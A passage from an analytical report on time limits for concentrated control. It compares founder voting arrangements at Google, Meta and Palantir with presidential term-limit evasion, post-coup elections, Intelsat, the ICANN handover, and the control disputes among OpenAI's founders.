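| She sells half of her ten-vote shares and half of her non-voting shares | 10% | 52.6% |
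| The company doubles its share count with non-voting shares | 10% | 71.4% |
| The company doubles its original share count with one-vote shares instead of creating non-voting ones | 10% | 52.6% |

Non-voting shares also lower the smallest stake that carries a majority. With ten-vote shares alone, that stake is just over 1/11 of the company. If the company gives out k non-voting shares for each existing share, and the founder sells all of hers, she needs only slightly more than

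1 / (11(1 + k)).

That is 4.5% of the company when k is one and 3% when k is two. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, a founder with a 4.5% stake gains from any decision that costs the company less than 22 times her private benefits, compared with 11 times before.

Google's founders got only part of this advantage because they agreed to a "stapling" rule, under which none of them could own more ten-vote shares than Class C shares. A founder who sold Class C shares therefore had to give up ten-vote shares too, as in the third row of the table. The plan still protected the founders from dilution by the company.

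The founders' votes carried the plan. A later shareholder proposal, ICCR's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote*, cites a New York Times estimate that only about 12.7% of Class A shareholders outside the company voted for it. Two shareholders sued. According to Courthouse News, they complained that the board committee had negotiated weakly and that the stapling rule would probably be loosened later to suit the founders. This prediction had not come true by 2020, when a prospectus from Alphabet, Google's parent company, still described the rule.

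Google settled in June 2013, the day before trial. It strengthened the stapling rule and promised to compensate Class C shareholders if their shares traded too far below the voting shares during the first year. The court approved the settlement in October and awarded the shareholders' lawyers $8.5 million. Lee (2015), in *Protecting Public Shareholders*, argues that the settlement probably didn't make the plan fair.

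The shares did trade at a discount. The Christian Science Monitor's *CEO's fight for control could cost Google half a billion dollars* put the company's market value at $368 billion, so the compensation came to about 0.14% of that. Google owed the money, not its founders, so the other shareholders bore most of the cost of their own compensation. The discount is also a poor measure of what control was worth to the founders, because it reflected the value of a vote to ordinary shareholders, whose votes were unlikely to change a result.

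Berger and colleagues count Google's Class C plan as a successful extension of founder control. Berger's law firm represented Google in the negotiations and the lawsuit. At the end of 2023, four years after they stopped running the company, Page and Brin still had just over half of the votes.

### Facebook's two attempts

Facebook proposed a similar plan in 2016, under which it would have issued two non-voting shares for each existing share. Zuckerberg had pledged to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him give away or sell two-thirds of his stake without losing any votes. In return, he accepted the departure clause described earlier.

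Facebook withdrew the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify in the shareholders' lawsuit. He said Facebook's share price had risen enough that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more. The withdrawal cancelled both the new shares and the departure clause.

Zuckerberg's control then grew without a new class of shares. When a company buys back one-vote shares and cancels them, a founder who doesn't sell holds a larger percentage of the remaining votes. Buybacks helped raise Zuckerberg's voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

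In October 2026 Meta, as Facebook is now called, announced a new plan to issue one non-voting share for each existing share. The company said it wanted to raise money, pay employees and make acquisitions without diluting anyone's votes. Zuckerberg also wanted shares he could sell to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires.

Neither aim on its own threatened his majority. Gerut reports that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of voting shares before he lost his majority. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that selling enough of his own shares to pay the tax could have cut his share of the votes to about 53%. But Zuckerberg told the board's special committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). Meta forecast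 that it would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, so his refusal gave him considerable leverage.

The committee met 33 times and at one point discussed resigning. Zuckerberg first asked for 20 non-voting shares for each existing share, plus a pay package. If he had sold all of those shares, he could have kept a majority of the votes with about 0.4% of the company (1/231). The committee called the request "excessive" and offered non-voting shares only if the tax passed, according to Dina's *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026).

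The final terms don't depend on the tax. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets them out:

- Zuckerberg can sell 20% of his non-voting shares at once. The other 80% are stapled, so to sell one he must also sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share.
- At the end of each quarter in which he has led the company full-time, as an executive or as executive chair, another 2.5% of his non-voting shares become free of this rule.
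- If he sells stapled shares without giving up the required votes, the same number of his ten-vote shares normally convert automatically.

The stapled shares will all be released after 32 quarters, or eight years. Zuckerberg, who owns 13.4% of Meta, could by then have sold half his stake and kept all his votes. Google's critics feared that its founders would later loosen their stapling rule, whereas Meta's agreement already includes a schedule for loosening its own. If Zuckerberg left the company, the releases would stop, which is milder than the 2016 plan, under which he would have lost his extra votes.

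Ordinary shareholders did not get to vote on the plan. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) explains that companies holding Zuckerberg's shares, with 56.1% of the votes, approved it in writing on 20 October and that the law required no other shareholder approval. A week later, two pension funds and two individual investors sued to stop the plan before it takes effect on 19 January 2027. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and that its members were not independent of him.

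A recent ruling gives them some hope. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company, wanted to change its shares so they could sell billions of dollars of stock and keep control. The company defended this as a fair way to keep its leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*. The Court of Chancery blocked the change in October 2026 because it found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. The Delaware Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal, according to a headline on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the Chancery judges will hear the Meta case in January.

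### Palantir's voting trust

Non-voting shares slow the loss of votes. The data software company Palantir went further and gave its founders a nearly fixed portion of the votes, however many shares they sell. When it listed in 2020, its founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel already owned ten-vote shares. The company added a special class, Class F, which works as follows:

1. A trust holds all the Class F shares. The founders agree to vote most of their other shares together, and a majority of the three decides how they and the trust vote.
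2. For each shareholder vote, the company counts the votes that the founders' other shares carry.
3. The Class F shares then receive as many votes as it takes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999%.
4. The founders must together own at least 100 million shares, including certain rights to shares, on the date that determines who can vote. If a founder leaves the agreement, this minimum falls.

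If the founders' other shares carry F votes and everyone else's carry V, the Class F shares carry almost V − F. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders own 60. The other shareholders have 940 votes, so the Class F shares carry about 880. If the founders sell 20 shares, their ordinary shares carry 40 votes and the other shareholders have 960. The Class F shares then carry about 920, so the founders keep the same percentage of the votes after selling a third of their ordinary shares.

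With 49.999999% of the votes, the founders lose only if practically every other vote goes against them. They can also keep some shares outside the agreement, which in some circumstances could take their combined votes above half.

The arrangement has no end date. It continues if a founder leaves his job, and if one founder dies, the others can keep it going. It stops working if the founders' combined holding falls below the minimum or they all leave the agreement. Both events depend largely on the founders' choices, as with the divestment triggers Winden describes.

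The minimum also becomes easier to meet as the company grows, because it is a number of shares rather than a percentage. It was about 6% of Palantir's shares at the listing and just over 4% by the end of 2024. A lone founder with ordinary ten-vote shares would have lost her majority of the votes when her stake fell to 9.1% of the shares. Palantir's structure was still in force when the company filed its annual report for 2024. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes a similar plan at the AI developer Anthropic.

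### When the rule-maker changes its mind

Stock exchanges, regulators and companies that compile share indexes set some of the limits on founder control. These bodies compete for business, and when they relax their rules, a founder may benefit without asking her own shareholders for anything.

In December 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority let companies whose shares carry unequal votes into the top tier of the London market for the first time in years, on strict conditions. The extra votes had to end within five years, only directors could normally hold them, and each share could carry at most 20 votes. Holders could use the extra votes only to stop their own removal from the board and, after a takeover, to resist the new owner.

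This attracted few founders, and Britain was losing listings to other countries. In July 2024 the regulator merged its main share categories and dropped both the five-year limit for individuals and the cap on votes per share. Institutions that had invested before the listing could also hold extra votes, but for no more than ten years. The five-year limit had lasted less than three years, so it never ended any founder's control.

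The index companies followed a similar course. Funds that track an index buy the shares in it, so exclusion reduces demand for a company's shares. In July 2017, a few months after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies whose shares carry unequal votes to its main American indexes, but let existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook stay. Berger and colleagues note that MSCI, another index company, rejected calls for a ban in October 2018. S&P reversed its 2017 decision in April 2023.

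That reversal made Palantir eligible for the S&P 500, which it joined in September 2024. The Trade Desk joined in July 2025, two months before it asked shareholders to extend Green's control by ten years. When S&P dropped its ban, it lowered R, the cost of keeping control in the condition K < pL + R, because keeping control no longer meant exclusion from the index.

A time limit written into a company's charter still applies after a listing rule is relaxed. The founder has to get the charter amended to remove it, though the regulator will no longer object. A founder can also seek different rules by having the company reincorporate in another state, as The Trade Desk did when it moved to Nevada.

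### Closing the gaps in a charter

To prevent a founder from using non-voting shares to keep control, a charter could require unaffiliated shareholders to approve any new class with fewer votes. This would stop the company from issuing non-voting shares to avoid diluting her. But a founder who can't avoid dilution may block share sales that the company needs, and Meta's negotiations suggest that this is a real risk. The charter could also make stapling permanent, with automatic conversion as the penalty, so that she could never sell shares without losing votes. Permanent stapling wouldn't stop the company from issuing non-voting shares, and it would make it harder for her to diversify her wealth or give it away while she still has good reason to run the company.

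A charter that allows a voting trust could set the founders' minimum holding as a percentage of all shares, including non-voting ones. At Palantir, a 10% minimum would have required the founders to hold about 234 million shares at the end of 2024 instead of 100 million. They would have had a reason to avoid issuing new shares, which is Winden's objection to dilution triggers. A fixed end date would avoid that problem but might remove the founders while their plan still needed them.

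Investors can protect themselves against changes in outside rules by putting the time limit in the charter itself and requiring a separate vote of unaffiliated shareholders to extend it. The charter would also have to require that vote for mergers and moves to another state. The drawback, which Berger and colleagues foresee, is that founders who doubt they could win an extension would ask for a longer time limit at the offering.

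## Time-limited power in governments and international bodies

Time limits on founders' control of companies have worked partly because a founder who ignored one would face a court she did not control. A president nearing the end of a final term may have appointed the judges, and may command the army and lead the party that can amend the constitution. Presidential term limits therefore show what happens when the person bound by a limit can influence the people who enforce it. Term limits also apply to every president, whereas founders choose whether to accept a time limit.

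### Presidents who reach their term limits

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 106 countries whose constitutions have limited presidents' terms at some point since 2000. They found 234 occasions up to August 2018 on which a president's last permitted term ran out. For each country, they used news reports and academic studies to establish whether the president tried to stay in office, how, and with what result. They counted formal proposals as attempts, but not jokes or hints. A president who won an extension and then reached the new limit was counted again.

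Presidents or their allies tried to get around the limit 60 times (26% of the occasions) and succeeded 40 times (17%). Versteeg and colleagues write that about a third of presidents tried, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. The one-third figure is higher than the 26% from their own counts, so the one-half figure may be too high as well.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
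| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting terms again | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can count the years, which makes a violation obvious. China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech, yet it amended the constitution in 2018 to remove the presidential term limit before Xi Jinping's second term ended. A clear date therefore has some force even where courts are weak, but it mostly leads presidents to change the rule instead of defying it. Jeff Green likewise changed the rule at The Trade Desk.

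Requiring a large majority for an amendment does little to constrain a president who can win that majority. In Rwanda, changing the president's term required the support of three-quarters of each chamber of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In 2015, parliament approved an exception for President Paul Kagame by a wide margin, and 98.9% of voters supported it. The exception made it possible for him to stay in office until 2034.

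Presidents who asked for more were also more likely to get it. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents ask for abolition and weaker ones settle for less. A modest request may therefore reflect weakness rather than restraint, and a president who is granted one can ask for more later. In Tajikistan, for example, the 1997 peace accord that ended the civil war led to a limit of one seven-year term, intended to give the Islamist opposition a chance at the presidency. President Emomali Rahmon won a referendum in 2003 that let him run twice more, and another in 2016 that removed the limit.

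Time limits may look reliable only because the founders who accept them are willing to do so. Among presidents, whose limits applied to everyone, about one in four resisted, and most of those who resisted succeeded. Presidents differ from founders in many ways, so the fraction doesn't carry over to companies. But it suggests that even if every founder who volunteered for a limit kept to it, some founders would probably resist a compulsory one.

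### What stopped the others

Of the 15 presidents who failed to amend the constitution, 12 met resistance they had not expected. In Malawi in 2002, Bakili Muluzi's proposal to abolish term limits fell three votes short of the two-thirds it needed in parliament, after eight members of his own party campaigned against it. He then proposed allowing just one extra term. By then, students, religious groups, business leaders and foreign donors had joined the opposition, and the weaker proposal never reached a vote. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested against an amendment that would have let Blaise Compaoré extend his 27 years in power. Protesters burned down the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign.

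Versteeg and colleagues argue that these surprises happen because people in authoritarian countries often hide what they think of the president, so he overestimates his support. An attempt to change a term limit also gives opponents who agree on little else a common cause. Politicians waiting for their turn can resist too. In Zambia and Nigeria, the presidents' own parties turned against the amendments.

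Courts stopped only one attempt, in 2010, when Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe. He stepped down although he was extremely popular. The same court had allowed him a second term five years earlier. In Niger the constitution prohibited any change to the term limit, and in 2009 the constitutional court ruled that Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay in office was illegal. Tandja replaced the judges and held a referendum on it anyway, and the army overthrew him six months later. Elsewhere courts helped presidents more often than they helped their opponents, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

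This count probably understates the effect of courts. A president who expects the judges to stop him may never try to stay past his term limit, and he is then counted as an ordinary departure. Attempts were rarest in the strongest democracies, where courts are usually most independent, although parties and voters there also make it harder to stay.

Another approach is to reduce what leaders lose by leaving. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that requires only a break between terms, because they can hope to return. The break also gives rivals time to grow stronger. The danger is that a president governs through a stand-in, as Vladimir Putin did when Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency. But this is difficult, and four of the six presidents who tried it failed.

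### Coup leaders who promise elections

After a coup leader removes a government by force, there may be nobody left in the country who can hold him to a promise, but many coup leaders still make one. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that before 1990 about a third of those who led successful coups against elected governments promised to restore democracy through elections, compared with 85% after 1990.

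Elections followed 11 of the 12 coups between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised them. The exception was Haiti's 1991 coup, which an international intervention reversed in 1994. The wait for elections elsewhere ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Gambia's Yahya Jammeh, who seized power in 1994, staged two sham elections before he won one in 2001 that foreign observers accepted.

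A coup leader can hold an election and still keep power. The coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers judged acceptable. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama ruled by decree for over seven years after his 2006 coup, and his party then won 59% of the vote. Some voters may have preferred these candidates, so a victory doesn't prove that the leader broke his promise. But the leader had chosen when to hold the vote and had governed until then. Bermeo found only one country, Lesotho, where political and civil rights later improved substantially.

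Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that most successful coups before 1990 installed a lasting ruler, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the difference largely to international pressure. Foreign governments couldn't compel a coup leader to hold a vote, but they could penalize him for refusing.

Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Powell (2024) writes in *The Return of Military Regimes* that in earlier decades, soldiers usually handed power to a civilian soon after a coup, even if they planned to run for office themselves. By late 2024, no African army that had taken power since 2021 had made such a handover. Niger's rulers plan to stay in power until 2029, according to Inclusive Peace's *Sahel Military Rule 2025 Status Update* (2026).

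Several of these leaders have held and won elections. Index on Censorship reports that Mahamat Idriss Déby took more than 60% of the vote in Chad in 2024, and that Brice Oligui Nguema won in Gabon with 90%. Both results were disputed. In Gabon and Guinea, courts certified the elections that turned coup leaders into constitutional presidents. In *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*, Asiedu considers this certification central to how such leaders now make their rule legal.

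A loss of foreign influence may be one reason for the change. Inclusive Peace notes that military governments in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, have ended security cooperation with France and found new partners in Russia, China and Turkey. If Goemans and Marinov are right about why earlier coup leaders held elections, a ruler with other sources of support has less reason to hold one. In the condition K < pL + R, his new partners have lowered R, what he loses by refusing to leave.

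### Intelsat and the American majority

Governments sometimes accept limits on their power in international bodies even though no court could enforce those limits. Some proposals for sharing control of advanced AI use Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held most of the votes. The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), tied each member's votes to its share of the investment, which was 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. An American company, Comsat, held the American votes and managed the system.

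The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. On major decisions, such as the type of satellite or the budget, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 votes. If the members remained deadlocked for 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5 votes for some of these decisions. Britain, with 8.4, could not supply even that alone, so the United States needed at least two partners for any major decision.

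New members would reduce everyone's share in proportion, but the treaty capped the newcomers' combined original shares at 17%. The American share could therefore not fall below

61% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%.

Dilution alone could never end the American majority. The other members had to rely on a renegotiation, for which the treaty set three steps:

1. The governing committee would report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969.
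2. The United States would call a conference within three months of the report.
3. The members would try to bring new terms into force by 1 January 1970.

This was a promise to negotiate, and the treaty expressly allowed the committee to consider making the interim terms permanent. Those terms would stay in force until the members agreed on new ones. Delay therefore favoured the United States, whereas under an automatic sunset clause it would have worked against it. However, an automatic end could have left working satellites with no agreed way to run them.

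The negotiations ran late, and a permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. The members had opened it for signature on 20 August 1971, according to the text published by Malta's foreign ministry. The agreement limited any one member to 40% of the votes on a new board of governors. The United States remained the largest member but lost its majority.

The promise lasted partly because everyone had expected the first terms to be temporary. COMSAT News (1969) explained that satellite technology was changing too fast in 1964 to foresee what a permanent organisation would need. Founders make a similar case for early control, but here both sides had also agreed when to reconsider the arrangement.

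The other members had meanwhile become more numerous and more useful to the United States. Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the first members were mostly industrialised countries. Membership grew from 11 in 1964 to 65 by the time of the conference, and those 65 countries accounted for 95% of international communications, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations, 1969*. An international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so a global network was of little use to the Americans without foreign partners. Any member could leave on three months' notice. The threat of leaving was probably more useful to the other members than any legal claim, because the treaty gave them no right to a particular share of the votes.

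### Supervision of internet names

The United States took 16 years longer than planned to give up its supervision of internet names. The domain name system lets a computer find the numerical address for a name, such as that of a website. In 1998 the American government recognised ICANN, a new private organisation in California, to coordinate the system. The government planned to withdraw by 30 September 2000, but its supervision ended only on 1 October 2016.

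For most of that time, ICANN did the technical work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. The government could keep its role by renewing the contract, and nobody outside the government could insist that it end. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role, but in August 2015 it extended the contract by a year because the plan wasn't ready. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* reports that NTIA also kept options to extend it for up to three more years.

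The handover became more definite once people outside the government had specific work to finish. Internet companies, engineers and other users drafted a plan, which ICANN's board accepted on 10 March 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?*, NTIA found in June that the plan met the conditions it had set in 2014. ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintained the central list of names, then completed a 90-day test of running the list without NTIA. On 16 August, NTIA announced that it would let the contract expire "barring any significant impediment."

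From that point the handover needed no further action by the government. Congress could still have intervened, and had required NTIA to report quarterly on the transition. The last report, NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016), records that the contract expired as of 1 October.

By then three administrations had supported the policy, according to NTIA, so one president's change of mind was unlikely to end it. The United States also had fairly little to lose by giving up the power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes it as "limited authority", exercised mainly through the contract. NTIA wanted private organisations to run the system instead of governments, and its own supervision was hard to reconcile with that aim. The recipient was also an American organisation that the United States had helped to establish. The handover still took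 16 years longer than planned.

### How the cases compare with companies

| Case | Trigger | Recipient | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company time limits | A date, with automatic conversion | Existing shareholders | A court the founder did not control | Extra votes ended at all seven companies that reached the date |
| Presidential term limits | A date | The next president | The public, the ruling party and sometimes a court | Presidents evaded 40 of 234 limits |
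| Coup leaders' promises, 1990–2012 | An election date the leader could postpone | The winner, who might be the leader | Mainly foreign governments | 11 of 12 led to elections, and the coup side won half of those judged acceptable |
| Intelsat | A scheduled renegotiation | Existing members | No court, but members could leave | American majority ended three years late |
| Internet names | The end of a contract that the government could extend | ICANN | Nobody outside the government | Supervision ended 16 years late |

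Both international handovers succeeded, so they show how a powerful holder can come to give up control but not how often it happens. In both, the recipient was already doing some of the work. Intelsat's members sat on its governing committee, and ICANN had coordinated internet names for 18 years. Neither handover depended on an enforcer strong enough to overrule the United States, which gained something by giving up control and didn't lose much. A coup leader, by contrast, could lose everything by leaving, and the government that should replace him doesn't exist until he allows an election.

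Founders are both easier and harder to remove than political leaders. A founder can't dismiss a judge or send police to break up a shareholder meeting. Leaving is also safer for her, since she keeps her shares and may profit if all shares carry equal votes. Versteeg and colleagues cite research by Alexandre Debs, who found that political leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterwards. A founder can normally expect that already. If she still refuses, the other shareholders have options that citizens seldom have. They can offer to pay her, as Hubbell's did, or sell their shares.

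A president needs other people's votes to change the rules, even if he gets some by bribery or intimidation, but a founder may own enough votes to change them herself. Public resistance, which stopped most of the failed amendments, therefore has no close equivalent in a company. If Malawi's president had personally held 48% of the votes in parliament, as Green did at The Trade Desk, eight rebels in his party would not have stopped him. Shareholders can sue or complain, but they can't outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes, however many of them turn up. The nearest substitute for public resistance is a separate vote of unaffiliated shareholders.

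A founder's lack of power over the courts also protects shareholders less than it appears to. Tandja had to replace his country's judges to escape a ruling, but a founder may be able to move the company to another state instead, as Green did.

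## Promises about control at OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2017, Elon Musk offered to hold control of OpenAI only at first. He never got control, so nobody can know whether he would have given it up. His co-founders had to judge the offer from emails and conversations, with no charter or court yet to rely on. They concluded that he might keep control even if he meant what he said.

### The 2017 negotiation

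Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to make sure everyone benefited. By mid-2017 they expected to need far more money for computers than they had planned, and they discussed forming a for-profit company. Musk was the largest donor.

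In August, Brockman and Sutskever asked for something close to a time-based sunset. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them and Musk, told him that they could accept him having near-full control at first if he gave the work enough time. But they wanted an "ironclad" guarantee that power would be distributed after two or three years, whatever happened to the founders. Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told them to go and start a company. Zilis had also listed their views on money and equity, so Musk may have been objecting to those.

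Musk's offer of 13 September set no date for giving up control. In the email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." Investors in the first round, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, whom he expected to be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Representatives of new investors and independent directors would then join until the board had 12 members, or perhaps 16.

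| Board size | Musk's seats | His share of the votes | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

An eighth director would have ended Musk's majority. But each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Any two of the other directors could also have blocked a newcomer, but the delay would have kept him in control, just as delay had helped the United States at Intelsat. Even on a board of 16, his four votes could have stopped any change in its membership.

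Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to own 50–60% of the company. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a majority of the votes and of the board would have let him amend the charter as well.

A week later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." He had told them he didn't want this, but they feared he would keep control as the company neared AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary." As evidence, they noted that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role.

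Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In the condition K < pL + R, this means they expected the value of keeping control, K, to rise enormously and the drawbacks of resisting, R, to shrink. They also admitted they had nearly accepted. The prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing him about control, just as a rising share price can make investors care less about their votes.

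Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and the talks ended.

### What Musk says he intended

Some of the September email supports Musk. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose." Someone determined to keep control would be unlikely to write that, although "we" included his co-founders.

He gave a similar account in court in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*, he testified that "initial control would make sense" because he was providing almost all the money. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, reports that he compared his planned stake with his stake in the carmaker Tesla, which began as a majority and had fallen to about 15%. Tesla shows that a founder's stake can shrink a great deal as a company raises money.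 It is weaker evidence that the founder's control shrinks too, since Musk still ran Tesla. At his rocket company SpaceX, he kept a majority of the votes.

Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). By Altman's account, when the co-founders asked who would have control if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children. DW reports Altman's claim that Musk initially suggested owning 90% of the equity. Altman also said that founders he had worked with seldom gave up power over a successful company (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*).

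The claim that Musk refused to sign a contract is the most damaging, if it is true. If Musk was sure that he would step back, he had little to lose by signing, and a contract would have made his promise believable. But Altman was a defendant with a strong interest in this account. Musk may also have wanted to keep his options open in a venture that he was funding and that might fail.

Sutskever and Brockman didn't fully trust Altman either. In the same letter, they told him that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, a job he later got, and that his stated reasons had changed. They worried about what any one person might do with control.

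### The promise Musk accused the others of breaking

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In his lawsuit, he alleged that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a charity and had broken that promise to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company.

Brockman's private notes from November 2017 contain evidence for both OpenAI's side and Musk's. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to leave for some time and signing a promise not to recruit its staff. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because it would be a lie if they had a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI presents this as a refusal to make a promise they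 might break. But Brockman also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. He added that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it would be "pretty morally bankrupt."

The court never decided which reading was right. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk had missed a three-year limit for filing suit. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

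The deadline mattered because OpenAI had changed in stages. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, raised billions from Microsoft and other investors, and restructured again in 2025. A plaintiff may have little harm to show after the first step, but may be too late to sue by the last. Musk said that the only question was when the defendants had stolen the charity, and he lost on timing. A dated sunset clause avoids this problem because everyone can tell when a founder has broken her promise to give up her extra votes.

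### Early promises to the public

OpenAI's founders also made promises to people outside the organisation. Their first plans left power with a few insiders. In June 2015 Altman proposed a five-person group that would include himself, Musk and Bill Gates. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. By November Altman planned a nonprofit with five directors and a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

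In 2016, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* in The New Atlantis. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why those involved got to decide what happened to him.

This was the closest OpenAI came to promising outsiders a direct vote on who would govern it. But Altman gave no date, and he didn't say who could vote or what powers the board would have. OpenAI could drop the idea without amending any document, and it never held such an election. By 2023 Altman was instead proposing that governments and international institutions write rules for AI developers. Such rules would limit what a developer could do but leave its directors in place.

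### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI made more specific commitments in its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles. It promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and wrote that its primary duty was to humanity. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first.

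OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to trigger the promise. It gave as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", a forecast that reasonable people can dispute until the event has happened. It left everything else to "case-by-case agreements", and no rival had a contract to enforce.

Despite its name, the Charter wasn't a corporate charter of the kind that contains a sunset clause, and OpenAI could replace it without a shareholder vote. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the new principles the company published in April 2026 omit the promise to stop and assist. Altman (2026) comes closest to that promise in *Our principles*, where he writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers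 to solve serious problems before going further, but he doesn't commit the company to stand aside for anyone.

In the new text, Altman promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI companies alone. But he doesn't say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to what body. He also says that the principles may change, and promises only to be open about when, how and why.

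OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. In its 2016 and 2017 filings, it aimed to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible and to work without needing a financial return, according to Fortune (2026). By 2026 its stated mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which a very uneven distribution could still satisfy. Even the older wording concerned only benefits, which an organisation can share widely while a few people keep all the control.

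### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership under its nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and assigned all returns above the caps to the nonprofit.

These terms had legal force, unlike Altman's remark about elections. The nonprofit had a right to the excess, and its board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those directors couldn't vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

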